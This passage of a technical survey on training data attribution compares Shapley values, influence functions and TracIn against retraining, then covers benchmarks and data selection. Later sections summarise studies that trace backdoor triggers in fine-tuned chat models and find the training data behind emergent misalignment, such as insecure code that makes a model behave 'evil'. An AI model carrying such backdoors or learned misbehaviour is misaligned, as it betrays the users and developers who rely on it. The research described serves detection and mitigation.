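| TracIn at every step | Roughly the fall in loss during the run | Matter directly | The starting parameters |
| SGD-influence | No fixed total | Matter directly | None |
| Integrated Influence | Fall in loss from the baseline | Matter through the models on the path | Chosen labels |

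The multilinear extension makes it easy to compare how semivalues treat copies. Suppose that m identical documents state a useful fact, and that having at least one of them adds u to the utility. If each document is present with probability t, a given document matters only when the other m − 1 are absent, so its derivative is u(1 − t)^(m−1). For m of at least 2, the scores are:

- leave-one-out: 0
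- Banzhaf: u/2^(m−1)
- Shapley: u/m

Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) derive the same formulas in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* for clusters of similar examples, where any one member can stand in for the rest. In a cluster of ten, each example has a Shapley value of u/10 and a Banzhaf value of about u/500. A low score can therefore mean that an example is useless or that it has many substitutes. If the validation set contains the clusters in the same proportions as the training set, u is proportional to the cluster size m, so every example has the same Shapley value. Shapley values then can't be used to identify redundant examples.

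Influence functions treat m copies of a document as one example with m times the weight. Each copy gets the same score, but the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the network fits the copies perfectly, their gradients vanish and they all score zero, as a single perfectly fitted document would. TracIn scores each copy for its own updates, so two copies in the same batch together score twice as much as one, even if the second adds little. The second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley reduces this double counting within a batch, but not between batches.

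The baseline can affect the sign of some scores, even when nobody chooses it deliberately. The Shapley values in the three-example model are calculated on the assumption that the model predicts 0 without any data. If it predicted −1 instead, its starting loss would be 4.5 rather than 2, and each example would contribute an extra 2.5 in the third of orders where it comes first. A's Shapley value would therefore rise from −0.0625 to 0.771. The ranking would not change, because all three examples gain the same amount. Leave-one-out effects would not change either, because they never involve the empty set.

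Data order and random seeds affect the rankings. TracIn can give identical examples such as A and B different scores because the training run used them at different times. A score based on retraining can also differ between them by chance, unless the utility is the expected performance over repeated trainings, as Wang and Jia suggest.

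## Tests of the scores against retraining

How accurate a score looks depends on what the test does to the training data. The three-example model has a different correct answer under each of four common tests:

| Test | A (or B) | C |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the example and retrain from scratch | −0.375 | 1.5 |
| Retrain on random subsets | 0 | 1.6875 |
| Replay the two-step run without the example | −0.101 | 1.219 |
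| Train the finished model for one more step without the example | −0.153 | 0.389 |

In the random-subset test, each subset includes each example independently with probability ½. The table gives the additive scores that predict the utilities with the smallest squared error, and this sampling makes them the Banzhaf values. The last test keeps the earlier multiplier of 1/6 for each gradient. After 100 more steps, its results would be −0.375 and 1.5, because this model has only one minimum.

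Each test favours the scores designed to predict what it measures. Retraining without a single example favours influence functions, at least in models whose loss has a single minimum. Replaying the training run favours SGD-influence and MAGIC, and training the model a little further favours plain dot products of gradients. Retraining on random subsets favours methods that learn from many retrained models. For example, *Datamodels* (2022) fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. It compared this with taking the difference in average output between models trained with and without an example. Given infinitely many models, that difference is a rescaled datamodel, but in practice it predicted outputs much worse than the regression on every measure.

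### When the seed matters more than the example

Suppose that removing an example raises the validation loss by 0.001, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between random seeds. The difference in loss between one model trained with the example and one trained without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, which is 14 times the effect. Reducing that standard deviation to half the effect requires averaging the losses of 800 models trained with the example and 800 trained without it.

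Retraining on random subsets gives a stronger signal. If 10,000 examples have independent effects of about 0.001 each, the loss varies by about 0.05 between random halves of the data, five times the seed noise. This is a practical advantage of the linear datamodeling score (LDS), but predicting the summed effects of many examples well doesn't guarantee that each example's score is reliable.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) argue that researchers should examine the variance of an example's effect as well as its average. They consider any evaluation unreliable if it uses pairs of training and test examples for which this variance is high.

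Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The outputs after retraining varied widely between seeds but had nearly the same distribution whichever example was removed. The correlation between individual predictions and the outputs of individual retrained models was therefore close to zero. It rose as they averaged both over more seeds, even though they chose the seeds for the full and reduced datasets independently.

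The scores are noisy too. Vary and colleagues point out that the scores depend on the particular model that training produced, on the random projection in TRAK and on random sampling in EK-FAC, so researchers often average several independent computations. Vary and colleagues also note that researchers usually evaluate each retrained model on every query. Each model's errors are therefore correlated across queries, so adding queries is a poor substitute for training more models.

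### Further training as the standard

Wei and colleagues designed their test for people who have only the finished model. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, they compared eight gradient-based methods with the results of actual further training on six datasets:

| Data | Model | Examples left out | Maximum further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (strength) | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs |
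| Energy (efficiency) | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs |
| FICO (credit) | Small network | 100 | 200 epochs |
| Folktables (income) | Small network | 100 | 25 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | BERT | 50 | 1 epoch |

The small networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. BERT is a pretrained language model, which the team had first fine-tuned for the task. The test then worked as follows:

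1. Continue training the finished model with a learning rate ten times smaller than before.
2. To leave out example i, subtract ℓ_i/n from the loss of every batch, which roughly cancels the example's usual weight over an epoch.
3. Repeat this with 100 random orders of the data and average the resulting test losses.
4. Subtract the mean result over all the left-out examples.

The last step adjusts for the effect of the extra training. Wei and colleagues first tried subtracting the result of further training on the full data. On Folktables and SST-2, this left a shift that was the same for all the examples but changed from epoch to epoch, which made the comparison very noisy. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, but the scores then sum to zero and measure only how the left-out examples compare with each other.

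The measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. It depends on both the relative sizes of the scores, which rank correlation ignores, and any constant added to every score, which Pearson correlation ignores.

Wei and colleagues plot the similarities against the amount of further training. The simplest method, Grad-Dot, takes the dot product of the training and test gradients at the finished model, so it is TracIn with only the final checkpoint. Its similarity started among the highest and fell as training continued. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA stayed steady or improved, but never reached the best values of the first-order methods.

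The decay has a simple explanation. As in SOURCE, the factor that multiplies an example's gradient in a direction of curvature h is [1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h after K steps at learning rate η. With η = 0.1, it takes these values:

| Further steps | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 100 |

After one step both directions count equally, as Grad-Dot assumes. Only after very long training do the factors match the inverse Hessian.

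On Folktables, influence functions computed with conjugate gradients eventually overtook the first-order methods. But the decay doesn't explain why influence functions never reached the first-order methods' best values. The further training may have been too short for them. Damping is another possible reason, because Wei and colleagues found that similarity rose with the damping constant, and heavy damping turns an influence function into a gradient dot product. The scores from DataInf, an influence method whose approximate inverse takes less computation, were already close to those of Grad-Dot, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95.

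All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data. In SST-2, the left-out sentences had effects close to zero, except for one or two at each extreme, so the similarity for a test sentence depends mostly on whether a method finds those few. Wei and colleagues concede that the gradient methods may not resemble further training at all on these two datasets.

Averaging over more random orders increased agreement, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. Influence functions were not always steady. When the further training used Adam instead of SGD, their curves for Concrete and Energy also rose to a peak and then fell.

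On the same two datasets, the gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with leave-one-out retraining from scratch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did find a signal in the concrete data, but they averaged predictions from many trained models, whereas Wei and colleagues took all their scores from one finished model. A single model's gradients may predict how that model responds to more training but predict little about a model retrained from scratch.

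Wei and colleagues also derive a correction for models that have not converged. If further training on the full data would move the parameters by Δ, the predicted movement from leaving out example i is roughly

(H + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ + Δ)

where H is the Hessian of the summed training loss at the finished model. The usual formula evaluates the example's gradient at θ and so ignores the movement that would happen anyway. They used the usual formula in their tests to match existing methods, so it remains unclear how much the correction would help.

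### How later work revised the fragility findings

The view that influence functions are fragile in deep networks comes in large part from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021). According to Wei and colleagues' summary, the paper found that the estimates were worse in deeper or wider networks, and when training used no weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

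Basu and colleagues measured the true effects by training the existing model further, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. They did not average over repeated runs or subtract the effect of the extra training. Bae and colleagues later showed in their gap analysis that this extra training can account for much of the apparent failure, so Basu and colleagues' 2021 results overstate the error in the influence calculation itself.

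The finding about width is also in doubt. According to Wei and colleagues, Zhang and Zhang analysed an idealised two-layer network in 2022 and found that influence functions improved as the network became wider. Like Basu and colleagues, they found that weak regularisation makes the estimates worse. In 2023, Schioppa and colleagues identified another limit: the parameters diverge with further training, so the predictions become less accurate.

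Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang applied influence functions to groups of training examples in their 2019 paper *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Lin and colleagues object that this approach assumes convex losses, which excludes deep networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins later found that even for logistic regression, which is convex, the usual estimates for removed groups were typically too small, though often in the right order.

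Adding up individual scores to score a group can also count near-duplicates several times over, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They score whole subsets by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them. One of their tests removes the top-ranked subset and measures how the prediction changes, which rewards methods that choose a varied set. The LDS instead tests sums of scores over random subsets, so a method could do well on one test and badly on the other.

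### The dattri benchmark

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, provide a software library and compare four families of methods on common tasks. For single removals they retrained a classifier of handwritten digits 5,000 times, once without each training example. They did this for both a logistic regression and a small neural network. For the LDS they trained models on random halves of each dataset. Their qualitative summary includes these ratings:

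| Method | Single removals, linear model | Single removals, neural networks | Random subsets, linear model | Random subsets, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | Much better than chance | Like chance | Much better than chance | Better than chance |
| TracInCP | Better than chance | Like chance | Better than chance | Better than chance |
| TRAK | Much better than chance | Like chance | Much better than chance | Much better than chance |

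Every method failed on single removals in the neural network, but the cause is unclear. Each removed example had only one retrained model, with no averaging over seeds, so the failure could come from poor scores, noisy retraining or both.

TRAK's success depended on averaging over models. On logistic regression, TRAK did worse than influence functions with one model and about as well with 10 or 50. On the larger tasks, which included a music generator with 13.3 million parameters and a text generator with 10.7 million, only TRAK with several models had a useful LDS. The library's influence methods ran out of time or memory on these tasks, which is little evidence about their accuracy. The benchmark also did not include EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues had already used on models with billions of parameters.

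Deng and colleagues also tested whether self-influence detects wrong labels. One method, Grad-Cos, divides the gradient dot product by the lengths of both gradients. An example's score for itself is then always 1, so this method can't find wrong labels, even if it does well on other tests. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* proposes label-noise detection as a way to evaluate scores for language models without the heavy computation of retraining, but this does not test whether the scores predict what retraining would do.

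### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mostly answer no to the question in their title, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They checked whether the highest-scoring training example for a query belonged to the expected category. The three tasks were to find the harmful examples behind a harmful answer, to match a query to training examples of the same class, and to find examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave.

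They compared two influence methods (LiSSA and DataInf) and a plain gradient dot product with RepSim, which measures the similarity of the model's internal representations. The percentages of correct top choices were:

| Task | Gradient methods, Llama 2 | RepSim, Llama 2 | Gradient methods, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of data | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5–92.5 | 100 |
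| Harmful examples, 8% of data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 | 10.0–21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 | 35.5–43.8 | 92.2 |
| Grammar, 10 classes | 14.0–39.0 | 100 | 32.0–54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0–99.0 | 100 | 94.0–96.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, 1 trigger | 72.0–73.0 | 100 | 79.0–82.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, 5 triggers | 26.0–42.6 | 100 | 16.3–20.0 | 95.7 |

These results are strong evidence against using the tested gradient methods to find examples of a known type. They are weaker evidence about influence, because the test assumes that the most influential examples share the query's category, which clearly favors methods that measure similarity. Li and colleagues also tested influence more directly by fine-tuning models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections produced better models for emotions and grammar, while all the methods did about equally well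 for arithmetic.

The comparison also may not have tested curvature properly. LiSSA often gave almost the same results as the plain dot product, which Li and colleagues attribute to damping. If they are right, the tests show that gradient similarity works poorly, but a better curvature approximation might give different results.

Another of their explanations is less convincing. Fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. They conclude that parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour. But an influence function also uses the direction of the movement, since it takes a dot product with the query's gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different effects on the loss it estimates.

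To check which data matters, *Under the Influence* trained GPT-2-type models on a full corpus and again without the sentences that carry a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. It then kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. With 5.6 billion training tokens, filtering cut accuracy on words like "anymore" that normally need a negation from 86% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%. The removed sentences therefore mattered as a group, at least for these queries.

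The next question was how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. To focus on it, the paper ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version of a query minus their influence on an incorrect version. The best figures for the influence methods were:

| Property | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" | Up to 51% |
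| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and plain gradient similarity was consistently weakest. TrackStar, which uses a different curvature approximation, did best on facts. BM25, the word-matching method, found reflexives perfectly and did as well as the best influence method on questions. It did worse on facts, partly because subtracting the score of the incorrect version left only the answer's name to match.

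Sentences without the property were not necessarily mistakes, since one like "the boy hurt his knee" could teach the model something relevant to "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by only 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points. The model may therefore have learned many facts from indirect evidence, which makes it hard to say what the correct ranking would be. The study used one seed, so it can't show how stable the rankings are.

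Two smaller results also raise doubts about the scores. In a preliminary, very small experiment, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) found a negative rank correlation in several domains between the average influence of a data source's documents and the measured benefit of including the source. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, found that every method it tried beat random selection of pretraining data, but that simple methods that don't use attribution beat gradient similarity.

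The meaning of "retraining" also varies between papers. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) retrains GPT-2 by fine-tuning its pretrained weights for three epochs on encyclopaedia text. This tests only the fine-tuning data, so good results would not show that the method can predict the effect of removing a document from pretraining.

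### Shapley values and gradient scores on the same task

Few studies compare Shapley values directly with gradient-based scores. *Scalability vs. Utility* (2019) compares Shapley-based methods with leave-one-out methods, including influence functions, which approximate leave-one-out. It reports that the Shapley-based methods often do better, both in theory under certain conditions and in experiments. Its experiments test how useful the scores are in applications, so they don't show how well each score predicts the effect of retraining. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) likewise treats Data Shapley, influence functions and TracIn as alternative ways to score examples so that the highest-scoring ones can be selected.

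Wang and colleagues compared In-Run Data Shapley with influence functions in experiments on the Pile. The In-Run scores were not Shapley values computed by retraining, and the first-order version of the method is TracIn.

Deng and colleagues left Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf out of the dattri library because these methods require too much retraining. According to their 2024 survey of software, the OpenDataVal library covers the game-theoretic methods but few efficient gradient methods, and pyDVL implements both Shapley values and influence functions but has no benchmark.

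No study seems to have compared how well retraining-based Shapley values, influence functions and TracIn predict retraining on the same network, let alone added SGD-influence or MAGIC and used all four kinds of test. Such a study could use a network small enough to retrain thousands of times, with several seeds for each subset. It should also vary the subset size, because testing only on random halves would favour Banzhaf values over Shapley values. The gap is wider for language models, since retraining-based Shapley values for individual pretraining documents would take far too much computation.

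## Choosing training data by score

The simplest way to select training data by score is to rank the examples and keep the highest. This treats the value of a training set as close to the sum of its members' scores. In the three-example model, A and B both have negative scores under most methods, so a user might remove both. That leaves C alone, with the same utility of 1.5 as the full set, although the summed scores predict a gain:

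| Score | Predicted gain from removing A and B | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.75 | 0 |
| Influence function | 0.667 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.125 | 0 |

Removing just one of the two zeros would have raised the utility by 0.375. Each zero does harm only while the other is present, and a separate score for each can't express that. (Banzhaf values, which are 0 for A and B, correctly predict no gain from removing both, but they also predict none from removing one.)

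The ranking is still useful here. C is the best training set of size one, and C with either zero is the best of size two. Choosing by any of these scores would give the same sets. Choosing a fixed number of examples requires only the right order, so it can work even when the sums are wrong. It can fail when the best choice of one example depends on which others the user keeps.

### Different utilities with the same scores

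*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, gives an example with three data owners. The validation data comes in equal parts from three sources, X, Y and Z, and a model's utility is the share of it that comes from sources in the training data. In one case, each owner has data from a different source. In the other, owners 1 and 2 both have X and Y, while owner 3 has Z:

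| Owners included | Utility, one source each | Utility, owners 1 and 2 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 with either 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every owner has a Shapley value of ⅓ in both cases. In the second case, owner 3 always adds ⅓, and owners 1 and 2 split the remaining ⅔. A buyer who can afford two datasets could choose any pair in the first case, but should avoid buying from both owners 1 and 2 in the second. The buyer can't learn this from the Shapley values, or from Banzhaf values, which are also ⅓ for every owner in both cases.

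Wang, Yang and colleagues generalize this in a theorem about any rule that uses only the Shapley values to decide which of two training sets has the higher utility. The rule has a lowest probability of being right over all utilities for which the first set is at least as good, and another over all utilities for which the second set is better. They prove that these two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

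The proof starts with a utility equal to the sum of the scores, then adds a bonus that applies only when exactly one member of some group of examples is present. When examples are added in random order, the first member of the group adds the bonus and the second removes it, so each member's average contribution from the bonus is zero and the Shapley values don't change. The right group and a large enough bonus can make either of the two training sets the better one. The three-example model has a bonus of this kind, since having exactly one of A and B adds 0.375 if C is present.

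The paper extends the result to other semivalues whose weights satisfy a consistency condition, including Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects. But it does not account for an exception with leave-one-out effects. If two training sets each omit one example from the full set, their utilities differ by exactly the difference between those examples' leave-one-out effects. The scores therefore determine which of these two sets is better, though they give no information about smaller sets.

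The theorem shows that any guarantee for Shapley selection has to rest on an assumption about the utility. It does not show that Shapley selection usually fails, because it covers every conceivable utility, including many that no learning algorithm would produce.

### When the ranking picks the best set

One such assumption is that k examples are clean, the rest are bad (for instance, mislabeled), and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the clean examples then have the k highest Shapley values and are the best training set of size k. The guarantee holds only for that size, so it doesn't help with choosing among the clean examples.

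A stronger assumption gives the best set of every size. It requires the utility to have the form

U(S) = f(w₀ + Σ over i in S of w_i)

where each example has a fixed weight w_i and f is an increasing function. The paper calls such utilities monotonically transformed modular functions. They allow diminishing returns to the total, but an example that helps one training set can never harm another.

Some simple classifiers fit this form. In a kernel classifier, each training example votes for its own label on a new point, and examples more similar to the point get larger votes. If the utility is 1 when the classifier gets a single validation point right and 0 otherwise, then w_i is example i's vote for the correct label, and f jumps from 0 to 1 when the total is high enough. Overall accuracy on many validation points usually doesn't fit the form, because each example's vote differs from point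 to point.

The three-example model doesn't meet this condition either. A would need a positive weight because adding it to C alone helps, and a negative weight because adding it to B and C together hurts. The ranking still picks the best set of each size, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The same guarantees hold for Banzhaf values, because the proofs require only positive weights on the comparisons between examples.

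To predict whether selection will work, Wang, Yang and colleagues fit a function of this form to the subset utilities measured while estimating the Shapley values. They divide the squared error of the fit by the variance of the utility. They also prove that the best possible fit has an error of at most

(1 − c) / (1 − ρ²)

Here c is the correlation between the utilities of two related random subsets, and ρ sets how much the subsets overlap. Because c cannot exceed ρ, the bound never falls below ½. This makes it a weak guarantee, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

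The experiments used logistic regression on several classification datasets, each cut down to 200 training examples. The team estimated Shapley values from the utilities of 40,000 subsets, then compared the highest-scoring examples with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On the original data, Shapley selection did slightly better or slightly worse than the average random subset, and much worse than the best one. When many labels had been flipped, Shapley selection came close to the best random subset or beat it. Results were similar with a small neural network.

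The test used the same validation data as the Shapley values. This favours Shapley selection, so its poor results on the original data are more convincing. Someone who has already trained 40,000 models on such data might do better to keep the best subset they tried, although this could also overfit the validation data.

The team then made 200 noisy versions of each dataset, flipping up to half of the labels. Shapley selection tended to find better subsets when the function fitted well, but the results varied widely when it fitted badly. Wang, Yang and colleagues are less confident about using the fitting error to compare datasets from different domains. Their results support using Shapley values to remove bad examples, but give little support for using them to choose among good ones.

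### Selecting with gradients

Score-based data selection for large language models usually relies on gradients. Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced LESS in 2024 to choose fine-tuning examples for a particular skill. LESS computes a gradient for each candidate, adapts the single-step influence to the Adam optimizer, and compares each candidate with examples of the target skill. Deng and colleagues describe LESS as offline selection, because the scoring uses a completed training run and a new model then trains on the chosen examples.

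GREATS, also from 2024, selects data online, during training. At each step, it uses a Taylor approximation, as TracIn does, to estimate how much each candidate example would immediately lower the validation loss, then greedily picks a batch.

Deng and colleagues place both approaches on one scale, according to how far ahead they look. Their procedure has a horizon of K steps:

1. Draw a random batch of candidates.
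2. Estimate how much training on each one now would lower the validation loss K steps later.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and update the model on them.
4. Repeat for the next step.

A horizon of 0 gives the scoring rule in GREATS, but not its greedy procedure. A horizon that reaches the end of training corresponds to offline selection.

The ranking of candidates can depend on how many steps ahead their effects are measured. Suppose one candidate lowers the loss by 1 along a direction with curvature 1, and another lowers it by 0.5 along a direction with curvature 0.01. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed validation gradient, ten further steps shrink the first effect to about 0.35 but the second only to about 0.495, so the candidate that was worse for the next step is better ten steps later.

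Looking further ahead captures more of this, but the approximation errors add up. Deng and colleagues expected the best horizon to grow as the learning rate falls, because the errors are then smaller. They tested horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 with a small network for handwritten digits, keeping 32 of every 64 candidates. The lowest test errors came at these horizons:

| Learning rate | Best horizon |
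|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5 steps |
| 10⁻³ | 10 steps |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 steps |

The pattern fits the prediction, but it comes from one small network. At the lowest rate, the longest horizon tested was the best, so the optimum may be longer.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu3, a collection of instructions, with 16 questions from another dataset as validation data. They updated either all the parameters or a small added set (LoRA), and the online methods looked two steps ahead. The table gives test perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

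| Method | All parameters, keep 50% | All parameters, keep 80% | LoRA, keep 50% | LoRA, keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Matching the influence score to the optimiser improved online selection as well as the score's accuracy. Online AdamW-influence did best throughout, but when it kept 80% of the data, its lead over the offline version was within the reported error. Deng and colleagues say that offline selection may still be competitive with low learning rates, short training runs or late-stage fine-tuning. They compared influence methods only with one another, not with random selection, so their results help in choosing a score but don't show that selection is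 worth the computation.

### Finding the data behind unwanted behaviour

A developer may also want to remove the examples that cause a particular behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, note that ordinary influence functions often favour training texts that share words with the query, even if the user cares about a broader trait. They replace the validation loss with a concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the trait. If f_v measures how strongly the model's activations point in that direction, the score of training example i is

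∇f_v(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ)

up to a sign and a constant factor. Here they remove the examples that most strengthen the trait.

The test case was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The four training sets covered biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems. Half the examples in each set were bad and the rest were harmless. The researchers ranked the examples by score, removed the highest or lowest scorers and retrained the model. Another language model then rated how "evil" the retrained model's answers were.

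For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the highest-scoring examples greatly reduced the evil ratings on all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores could make the model more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, the rating was near 1% after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

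The test involved retraining, so its result is good evidence that the scores find groups of harmful examples. However, the data mixes clean and bad examples in the way that makes selection easiest.

Kowal and colleagues derive two simpler scores by leaving out the Hessian and simplifying the remaining gradient terms. The simpler of the two, Vector Filter, is the dot product of the concept vector with the model's activations on a training example. The other, Projection Difference, compares the example's activations with those for the model's own answer. Vector Filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142 seconds. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

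The simpler scores often worked well when the training data resembled the trait in question, as with dangerous medical advice. They were less reliable for the maths mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. For sycophancy, Projection Difference beat the more elaborate Concept Influence on two of the four Qwen datasets.

In a more realistic test, the team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised a conversational ability score from 38 to 67, but raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same ability score and an evil rating of 0.8, the best result of all the methods. The lower evil rating may come partly from using less data, because both ability and evil ratings rose with the amount of training.

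Removing whole documents can make a model worse at predicting text while only partly reducing an unwanted behavior. In 2025 work discussed by Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to trace toxic outputs in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%.

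The document scores didn't separate toxic passages from common words or from unusual words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries, looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens and penalised the selected tokens, about 2% of the total, during training. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, and fluency stayed close to its original level. Penalising the same tokens also worked in models with up to a billion parameters, but these models trained on the same text, so the test doesn't show that the method would work on new data.

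### Past contribution and future usefulness

Even an accurate score for a finished run can be a poor guide to what to train on next. In the three-example model, C has a high score for the finished run. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step on C moves θ from 0 to 1.5 and lowers the validation loss by 1.875, but a second step lowers it by only 0.094, and a third raises it by 0.164.

Matlin and colleagues define the value of a change to pretraining data by its effect on a chosen measure, given the current checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training budget. The value can change if any of these does. For example, material that seemed useless early in training may become useful once the model has learned the concepts that the material builds on.

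They see little lasting value in a ranking of documents, because it is specific to the training run that produced it. They would rather use attribution to find properties of useful text, such as a kind of structure or content, and then filter new data for those properties without computing more gradients. Any explanation of why a document scored highly would need its own test, since topic, source and repeated phrases could each produce the same score.

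They argue that researchers should compare such a filter with simpler ones, giving each the same total resources. They sketch a test in which researchers study a model trained on 10 billion tokens, derive a filter, and use it to select 10 billion tokens from a separate collection to train a billion-parameter model. The total includes the resources used to discover the filter. Researchers testing a competing method, such as filtering by perplexity or with a text classifier, may use the same amount on more training data or on trying different mixtures.

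The attribution-based filter would have to beat the best competitor over at least three training runs per method, without losing more than about half a percentage point on other abilities. If it failed on two target abilities, that would count against Matlin and colleagues' proposal at that scale. This is a demanding test, and they report no experiments.

### Comparisons at equal total cost

Scoring training data can take more compute than it saves. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on the example once. Suppose that training on a whole pool takes 100 units of compute, and that a user scores the pool with a model of the same size and then trains on the top-scoring 5%. The total is about 105 units, more than training on everything. With a scoring model one-tenth the size, the total drops to about 15 units, so the fair comparison is with training on a random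 15% of the pool, which takes the same compute.

Yin and Rush's *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) studied this trade-off for fine-tuning language models across several tasks, model sizes and budgets. Many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of compute, and methods that needed less compute usually did better. The paper estimates that gradient-based selection is worth the compute only if the model being trained is about ten times as large as the model used to select the data. For selection by perplexity, the ratio is about five. It could then be reasonable to use a 7-billion-parameter model to select data for a 70-billion-parameter model, provided that the selected data also suit the larger model.

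*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion for image classifiers. It compares six elaborate selectors with simple strategies at eight budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet. A simple strategy performed best at all sixteen. On Tiny ImageNet, the best strategy was always either full-data training or RS2, a form of repeated random sampling.

At the smallest compute budgets, the more elaborate methods could not finish selecting data. For one of them, Herding, leaving out the compute used for selection would not have changed which method won any comparison, so its selections were also worse. This is evidence against compute-intensive selection in general, rather than against attribution scores in particular.

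The amount of compute LESS needs depends heavily on the setup. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) reports that one selection took 187 GPU-hours, of which comparing candidates with the target took only 1.8. Almost all the rest was for warm-up training and computing candidate gradients, and users can save and reuse the results of both. LESS therefore becomes attractive when users have to select data from one fixed pool for a very large number of targets.

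*Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) reports that scoring took an average of 3.2 GPU-hours with LESS and 2.8 with CAP, the method the paper proposes. On a test of school mathematics, training on about 2,500 examples chosen by CAP worked as well as training on 8,000 random ones. The number of examples saved isn't enough to judge a method, because CAP saves compute only if training on another 5,500 examples would take more than the 2.8 GPU-hours spent on scoring.

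The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes that compute-intensive selection generally makes sense only when enough training follows for the savings to offset the compute used. In the Pile filtering experiment, for instance, scoring took far more training steps than filtering saved.

The compute budget also affects which data is best. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) chooses the amount and content of the data together for a fixed amount of training. Matlin and colleagues cite pretraining experiments in which models trained on filtered text did better at first, but models trained on unfiltered text overtook them once the filtered text had to be repeated too often.

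Some evidence also favours attribution. Matlin and colleagues list several systems that use influence estimates to adjust the data during pretraining, with reported gains at equal compute, though some of the policies tested did worse. One of these systems, MATES, measures the effect of a few examples directly and trains a small model to predict the effect of the rest, which avoids computing a gradient for every candidate.

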